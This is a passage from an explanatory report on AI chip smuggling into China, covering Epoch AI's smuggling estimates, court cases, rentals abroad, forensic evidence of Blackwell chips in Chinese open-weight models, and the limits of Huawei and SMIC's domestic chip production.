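Epoch AI's median estimate is about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. It calculates this by repeatedly drawing a random value for each uncertain number instead of using midpoints.

Nearly all of that spread comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a rate between 10 and 80 per cent, although a footnote in the same report gives the upper limit as 60. In the rough calculation above, a rate of 80 per cent gives 190,000 H100e and a rate of 10 per cent gives 1.5 million, which together span almost the full interval. No one has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI is guided by the rates for tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect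 about 33 per cent. It also argues that detection should be higher than for drugs, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the paperwork.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Sellers are fairly easy to find, because trading in these chips is not illegal there and they need customers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. For that year Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Roughly the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale is 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, who would sell 120,000 chips in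 total. Some buyers import chips themselves, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000 chips.

For 2025, the model also allows for much larger sellers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China during the three months of the H20 ban, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth. The resale method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e over both years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

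Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate, and arrives at 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of this interval may be too high. It is above the low end of either estimate alone because averaging independent estimates cancels out some of their errors, but these two are not fully independent. Both rely on investigative journalism, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may include some of those in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging would not remove an error that both estimates share.

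### Three estimates with a common ancestor

Two earlier estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024 in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, and concluded that smuggling probably undermined the controls significantly. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the CNAS figure to 2025. These are the central figures as Epoch AI reports them:

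| Smuggled chips | CNAS (2024) or ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, number of chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| 2025, number of chips | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI counts only 23 per cent more chips over the two years, but 47 per cent more computing power, because it assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the 2025 total, and it counts each B200 as about 2.5 H100e. The Financial Times provides good evidence for that assumption, describing the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the black market. The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's figure builds on the one from CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed its resale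 method from CNAS.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 advanced chips entered China through disguised shipments in 2024 and 2025, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million. A press article by Fernholz misreports the estimate as about two million. The mistake may come from Epoch AI's estimate of China's total compute, which is about two million H100e.

If the central estimate is right, smugglers supplied three times as much computing power as all the legal H20 sales, or roughly as much as the American lab xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. At the bottom, smuggling would be an important but secondary source, and investigators would already know about most of it.

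### Supermicro and Megaspeed

One indictment covers half of the computing power in the known cases. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged people working at Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. It alleged that they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company, which the indictment calls Company-1. According to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank of that name, the defendants allegedly sent the servers through Supermicro's Taiwan office, then set up "dummy" servers with false serial numbers in warehouses so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there.

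The amount that reached China is less certain than the headline figure. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers, shipped in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the remaining servers went to China, because Company-1 could not have stored or used so many. Prosecutors have yet to prove any of this in court. They brought these charges alongside others, and CyberScoop reported in April that they had charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. In a smaller case involving a company called Hao Global, the parties to a plea deal accepted that 1,776 H100s had probably reached China.

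The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. This Singaporean cloud company became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a complicated ownership structure whose owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips in its own inspections. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero.

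Fernholz reports that the American and Singaporean governments have both investigated Megaspeed, and that Nvidia vouched for its data centres after visiting them. By mid-November 2026, neither government had confirmed that Megaspeed smuggled chips. That month, Bloomberg also alleged that a company linked to a Megaspeed executive had helped smuggle banned chips to a data centre in Shanghai.

Nvidia's inspections are weak evidence either way. The company profits from the sales and, as FDD notes, long dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales". An inspection also shows only where the chips were that day. In one case on Epoch AI's list, Nvidia sent staff to check an installation because the order was so large, at $120 million, but the broker still got the chips to a Chinese buyer.

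### A gap of $3.2 billion in the trade data

Mismatched customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught, because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In September 2026 Epoch AI judged the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* places the suspicious trade between April 2024 and June 2025.

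The chips may appear only in the Chinese figures because an exporter in Malaysia who declares them invites questions about a US licence, while an importer in China has no such reason to hide them. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Goods may pass through a port without entering the local figures, and customs offices can value the same shipment differently or attribute it to different countries.

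If the whole $3.2 billion had been spent on servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the 660,000 in Epoch AI's central estimate. At black-market prices, it would have bought perhaps half as much. The trade data are therefore consistent with large-scale smuggling but can't confirm the full 660,000, most of which would have had to arrive by other routes or under other labels.

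Malaysia's own imports have grown even faster. Taiwan, where most of these servers are assembled, exported $3.4 million worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Smuggling explains only some of this growth. Malaysia has also built many data centres, and their customers include Chinese companies.

### Renting chips abroad

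Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent these chips without breaking US law, since the provider shipped nothing. Exceptions included customers on a US blacklist, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 added conditions about remote users. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that those conditions were attached to licences for newly exported hardware, so they did not apply to chips already in place.

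Some of the rentals were very large. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwell chips had gone into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that gave ByteDance the use of about 90,000 H100e, equal to 14 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. American companies can also rent computing power to Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* mentions a recent deal between Tencent and the American cloud company Oracle.

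In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models in local data centres and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Their company had done this before through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore grew stricter, the data centre asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware. Renting lets a developer use the best chips, but in cases like this it also takes time and money that an American competitor doesn't have to spend.

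Remote access is harder to count than smuggling because customs data show where chips arrive but not who uses them, and data centres rarely publish their customer lists. Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Counting each chip as one H100 gives 275,000 H100e, and the Blackwells among them would push the total well above that. Chinese customers rented only some of this capacity, and smugglers may have moved some of the chips on to China, so this figure may overlap with the smuggling estimate. Even so, Malaysia alone had enough chips that renting could have supplied compute on the same scale as smuggling.

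Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the news site TechCrunch that it made no sense to deny a company chips in mainland China but let it use the same chips in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals above a fairly low threshold, but Chinese developers could have lawfully used them for any model they had trained by then.

### Traces of Blackwell in the models themselves

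On 12 November 2026, four days before the new rule became public, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, reported that six recent Chinese models contain numerical patterns typical of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. His method needs a model's parameters, or weights, so it works only on open-weight models.

Before training begins, software fills the model with seemingly random starting values. A generator called Philox calculates them from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same values. PyTorch, the software that most developers use, divides this work among many parallel threads, each of which fills positions at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from DePue. With 48 threads, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, it puts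 the same values in positions 1, 41 and 81.

The number of workers depends on the chip. Nvidia's chips consist of streaming multiprocessors, processing units that each run up to 2,048 threads. A Hopper chip such as the H100 has 132 of these units, a B200 or B300 has 148, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152. An H100 can therefore run up to 270,336 threads and a B200 up to 303,104. Because these totals differ, the same seed leaves the same values in different places.

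Training changes most, but not all, of a model's starting values. A model's vocabulary usually includes some symbols that never occur in its training text, and the rows of weights for those symbols can stay exactly as they were. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout, looking for one that would reproduce such rows. With so many attempts, some wrong answers will fit quite well by luck, and he calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The strongest match he found for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above chance. He also tested his answers on weights he had left out of the search.

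As a control, DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It gave the right answer for all 24, Financial Express reports. The six models with Blackwell patterns, all released since April 2026, are these:

| Model | Developer | Chips that fit | Test on a real Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows identical |
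| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | All 13 rows matched |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

The test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the most convincing. DePue found that DeepSeek had used the same seed for this model as for its older DeepSeek-V3, so he could run the same software with that seed on two chips and compare the results. Of the 469 V4-Flash rows he selected, a B300 reproduced 445 bit for bit and an H100 reproduced none. Of the 24 rows the B300 did not reproduce exactly, 16 were very similar and training had partly changed the other eight, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*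 (2026). For DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. Changing the seed by one eliminated the match.

Earlier models from all four companies fit Hopper chips, which suggests that the companies moved to Blackwell during 2026. Kimi K2.7-Code contains both patterns, with a small Blackwell part added to older Hopper weights. The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still fit Hopper, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. A Hopper pattern does not show whether a company got round the controls, because the H800 that Nvidia sold legally in China leaves the same pattern as the H100 and H200.

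### Whose chips, and where?

AMD chips remain a possible explanation for five of the six models. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, but DePue got one to produce the Blackwell layouts by switching on only 148 or 152 of them. He considers this explanation very unlikely, because a developer would have little reason to disable half of every chip. He could rule it out only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because Nvidia and AMD chips round some calculations differently. That model's surviving weights included 377 values that would differ between the two, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The use of AMD chips would not change the policy question much either, since The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the US restricts those chips too.

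More importantly, the pattern identifies only the chip that produced the starting values. A company could create those values on one Blackwell machine and train the model on other hardware. One model can also inherit the pattern from another, as Kimi K3.1-Pro did from K3, so the six models represent at most five separate training runs. The pattern is also the same whether the chip was in Shanghai or Malaysia, and whether its user had bought, smuggled or rented it. DePue's report acknowledges all of this and does not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

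Other accounts do say where the chips were, but they rely on anonymous sources or unpublished intelligence. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged scheme, in which smugglers installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such reports far-fetched. Two months later, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia and that the company would probably remove traces of American chips before releasing its next model. If DeepSeek tried to remove these traces from the V4 models, it missed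 some. DePue found no pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but that could have several explanations.

Accounts of the chips used for Kimi K3 conflict. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. The Information's sources described Blackwells at two Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware relays their claim that Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across several data centres. Nvidia's usual eight-chip servers contain the B200 or B300, while DePue's pattern for K3 fits the GB200 or GB300. His result therefore fits Kratsios's account better, but both accounts could be true if Moonshot created the starting values on one system and did some of the training on another.

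Outsiders have only partly checked the study. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese labs. According to Soha, the public code covers five sets of weights but not those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on real chips. The Vanguard found no comment from the four developers. But anyone with a B300 and the published weights could test the central claim about V4-Flash, so a serious error there would be hard to hide for long.

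### How many Blackwells did the models need?

DePue also used each model's size and amount of training data to estimate how many chips its training run took. He assumed that the developers trained each model on the same kind of chip that produced its starting values. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he estimated 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks at 35 per cent of their rated speed, but his full range is 250 to 4,500 chips. The iXBT article gives 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. At $70,000 per chip, the clusters for V4-Pro and K3 would have cost roughly $200 million to $300 million each. The Vanguard reports that the study gives its chip counts with low confidence.

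These figures are rough, but they are small compared with the supply. Twelve thousand Blackwells equal about 30,000 H100e, less than 5 per cent of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in by the end of 2025. ByteDance alone reportedly had three times as many Blackwells in Malaysia. Even if customs officers had stopped nine out of ten smuggled chips, the rest would have provided enough computing power for all five runs. But these estimates cover only the final training runs. Labs also need chips for earlier experiments and for serving users, and DePue thinks their total spending on restricted chips is probably in the billions of dollars.

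## Can China replace foreign chips with its own?

China can already use its own chips for much of the work of running AI models, and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a very large model on them. But China makes far fewer chips than it would need to match American supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's output would still be about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), nearly twice what smugglers brought into China in 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimate.

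An AI chip needs a processor with very fine circuits, fast memory, a package that joins the two, and software that lets developers use it. Export controls mainly affect the processor and the memory.

### Fine circuits without EUV machines

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and now relies on SMIC, a contract manufacturer in Shanghai, to make their processors. SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. (The number names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any part of the chip.) TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has moved on to 3 nanometres, but US rules stop it from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

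SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine circuits with older deep-ultraviolet machines, using a method called multiple patterning. This method splits a pattern that is too dense for one exposure into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, fitting each set of lines between the lines already there. Every extra round takes up machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chips. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same until 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports from a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor that N+3 is denser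 than SMIC's earlier processes, but that the chip is still much less efficient than foreign ones.

SMIC also throws away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Large chips suffer most. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a piece of silicon of area A has none is

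Y = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone processors work. These measure 137 square millimetres, so D is about 0.26, and the formula gives the following yields for larger pieces of silicon, or dies:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Share without a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | about 400 | 35% |
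| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | about 665 | 18% |
| A die near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% |

Actual yields may be higher, because a manufacturer can switch off the damaged part of a chip and sell the rest. But the pattern probably explains why Huawei made its 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, smaller than its predecessor, the 910C. The 950 is also slower, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, compared with 12,000 for the 910C.

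McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this decline may mean SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep the controls, suspects that TSMC made most or all of the earlier Ascends. TSMC produced nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 for orders placed through other companies. A teardown of the 910C also found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, so that chip is a poor guide to what China can make by itself.

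Fifteen Chinese chip designers now compete for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, according to the commentary *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. If those figures are monthly, Huawei needs only part of the current output. A wafer fits about 140 dies the size of those in Huawei's 950. At a yield of 35 per cent, that makes roughly 50 good dies, enough for 25 two-die chips, so 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month. Phone processors and rival AI chips compete for the rest, but on these numbers something other than wafer supply should limit Huawei's production first.

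### Memory runs short first

According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips China can make. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in late 2024, just before the controls on memory took effect. A Huawei 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before manufacturing losses. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

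China's main hope for replacing foreign HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two products. The 950DT uses HBM and can move 4 terabytes of data per second. The 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes per second and probably uses a cheaper type of memory, similar to the kind in phones. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt. Slow memory matters less in prefill because the chip can process many words together, doing more arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. Writing the answer depends more on fast memory, so Huawei reserves that work for chips with HBM.

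Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below shows Epoch's unit counts multiplied by each chip's speed.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
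| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

These rows add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e, so Huawei would produce 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung parts and calls the result highly speculative, but it adds only 40,000 H100e for the 950DT and hardly affects the total. The 2025 estimate of 800,000 Ascends is also uncertain. McGuire chose it as a deliberately aggressive assumption, and in June of that year the US Commerce Department had expected China to make 200,000 AI chips.

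### Why 4 per cent might become 1 per cent

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. That would be about double the 2026 share for chips with Chinese HBM, which supply about 120,000 H100e that year, or 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. The 4 per cent figure isn't comparable because it isn't limited to those chips.

Epoch AI splits the difference between the companies into the amount of usable HBM each has and the amount of compute each pairs with a gigabyte of it. For 2026 and 2028, the gaps are

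73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

11 × 9 ≈ 100

China catches up quickly on memory, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which cancels out most of the gain. Memory bandwidth is a better guide to inference than arithmetic, and by that measure Huawei's share is 3.2 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent.

The 2028 estimate assumes that Huawei gets 65 per cent of CXMT's HBM, down from 75 per cent in 2026 as other Chinese designers expand. It also assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. It leaves out chips like the 950PR, which supplies three times as much compute in 2026 as the chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei's published plans include no more chips of this type, but the company could change those plans if memory stayed scarce. So 1 per cent is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. An upper limit might be 11 per cent, which would require Huawei to smuggle ten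 times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion.

More optimistic accounts of Chinese memory are mostly about its quality or its revenue. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, forecasts that China will make memory of the newest class, HBM4, in 2028. Huawei's roadmap implies slightly older memory by then. Either could happen without much change to the number of stacks China makes. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier. CXMT attributed this partly to higher capacity and partly to higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage, and most of what it sells is ordinary memory rather than HBM.

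### Packaging, and the plan to build upwards

A package joins the processor dies and the memory on a densely wired silicon base. A packaging fault wastes good processors and scarce memory, and a fault in a larger package wastes more of both. China is better placed in packaging than in lithography. Companies such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and US controls don't cover most of the machines for the newest bonding methods.

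Huawei's roadmap depends heavily on packaging. The company plans to quadruple performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold increase must come from larger dies or more dies per package. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so Huawei will have trouble narrowing the gap this way.

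Huawei also plans to stack Ascend processor dies on top of each other from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of older transistors could match the density of a much newer process. But a stack works only if both dies work. If Huawei bonds dies without testing them first, about half of two-die stacks would work for a phone processor, where 70 per cent of single dies are good. For an 800 mm² die, where 12 per cent are good, under 2 per cent of stacks would work. AI chips also give off far more heat than phone chips, and a stack is harder to cool. Huawei is therefore practising on phone chips first, starting in 2026. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chip, Feynman, in 2028 and will make it on a much finer process.

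### Software

A layer of software beneath PyTorch and similar tools turns AI programs into efficient instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's layer is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN, which is more than a decade younger. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN buggy, crash-prone and badly documented, and that Huawei sends teams of engineers to help large customers convert their code. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

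Better software can raise performance as much as several years of hardware progress. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens (words or parts of words) per second per chip with one program for serving models, and 9,228 with another. Huawei could therefore get more from its chips by improving CANN, even if SMIC's manufacturing doesn't improve. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and the 950 can run programs written in a style closer to CUDA's. As Chinese labs use Ascends more, they will also find more faults for Huawei to fix. But Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind.

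### An Ascend beside an Nvidia chip of the same year

A comparison of speeds is fair only at the same precision, or number of bits, as within each pair in this table:

| | Ascend 910C (2024) | Nvidia B200 (2024) | Ascend 950DT (2026) | Nvidia Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (trillion operations per second) | 752 at 16 bits | 2,250 at 16 bits | 2,000 at 4 bits | 35,000 at 4 bits |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 192 | 144 | 288 |
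| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| Link to other chips, one way (terabytes per second) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Nvidia's chip was three times as fast as Huawei's in 2024 and is more than 17 times as fast in 2026. Part of that increase comes from Nvidia's emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic, which suits inference better than training. Nvidia's 2025 chip, the B300, is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4 bits but only about five times as fast at 8 bits. Nvidia's advantage in memory bandwidth grew from 2.5 times in 2024 to 5.5 times in 2026.

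Comparing chips at different precisions can make an Ascend look much better. Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200. The 950PR performs about as many operations per second at 4 bits as an H100 does at 8 bits, but when both run at 8 bits it is half as fast. Practical performance may also differ from the rated speed. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 76 per cent of an H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers reportedly measured 60 per cent.

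### Using 384 chips in place of 72

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips with fast optical cables so they can work as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, has 72 chips in one rack. Based on the figures in the table, the Huawei system performs 289,000 trillion operations per second, 1.8 times as many as 72 B200s, and has 3.6 times as much memory.

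It also needs more than four times the electricity. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that 42 of these systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each, while an NVL72 draws roughly 130. That is about 2.4 times as much power per operation. China generates plenty of electricity, so it can probably supply the extra power. Cunningham also estimates, from a model rather than measurements, that the 950DT needs only a third as much energy per token as the 910C, which would make it about equal to Nvidia's GB300 at inference.

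Linking chips together also uses up Huawei's limited supply, which is a more serious problem. One Huawei CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as an Nvidia NVL72, and Huawei makes only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

Larger systems are also harder to use well. In an NVL72 or a CloudMatrix, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips, too many for such a network. It will group 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and traffic between distant chips will have to share the connections between racks and pods. The advertised 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well the whole system works.

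### Horinger and the largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e of capacity from Ascend chips, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers, and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI checks satellite images for finished buildings and spinning cooling fans, then estimates the number of chips from the cooling equipment and the types of Ascend available at the time. The site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

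China has a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and also running on Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts this data centre, which may be ByteDance's, at 123,000 H100e, only about a tenth of Colossus 2.

Horinger is two years behind the record for the world's largest data centre. According to Epoch AI, it reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026, and the largest data centre had 80,000 in August 2024. The record has since doubled every seven months. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year and a half, while Epoch AI projects that Horinger will less than double, to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Much of Horinger's growth comes from a building with room for 100,000 of the 950DT chips. If the building fills 76 per cent of its racks, as is typical in the area, it adds only 38,000 H100e.

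### Most of the home market and little of the world's compute

Forecasts for the Chinese market sound far more optimistic. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, predicted in *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) that domestic chips would take about 50 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Eight months later, the firm raised the forecast to nearly 90 per cent in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026).

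Such figures are compatible with Epoch AI's because the two divide Chinese production by different totals. The home share is Chinese chips as a fraction of all chips sold in China, so it rises when China makes more or imports less. The world share is Chinese chips as a fraction of all chips made worldwide, so it falls when other countries' production grows faster than China's. Suppose China makes 10 units of compute and imports 10, while the world makes 250. Its home share is 50 per cent and its world share is 4 per cent. If the next year China makes 15 and imports 1.7, while the world makes 500, its home share rises to about 90 per cent and its world share falls to 3 per cent.

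TrendForce probably raised its forecast for the domestic share partly because imports looked less likely to arrive. In December it forecast that imports such as Nvidia's H200 would take nearly 30 per cent of the market, but by August it considered successful H200 shipments highly uncertain. TrendForce also credits better Chinese manufacturing and packaging, but if the imports fail to arrive, the domestic share will rise even if Huawei makes no additional Ascend chips.

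China's share also looks larger when analysts count chips rather than compute. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI accelerators in 2026, more than double the year before, which would give them about 13 per cent of the world market. Epoch AI's estimate would put Huawei's output at 25 per cent of Nvidia's by number of chips but under 4 per cent by compute, because each Ascend chip is much less powerful. In 2025, Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI cards in China, 41 per cent of the total, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, many of them probably more powerful, so the Chinese share of compute was probably lower.

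For Chinese AI developers, the amount of compute matters more than where the chips are made. If 90 per cent of China's AI chips were made at home, the country would be less exposed to new American export controls, but its developers might also have less compute than they wanted.

### What domestic chips do now

Until recently, Chinese developers trained few of their language models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent used Western hardware. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

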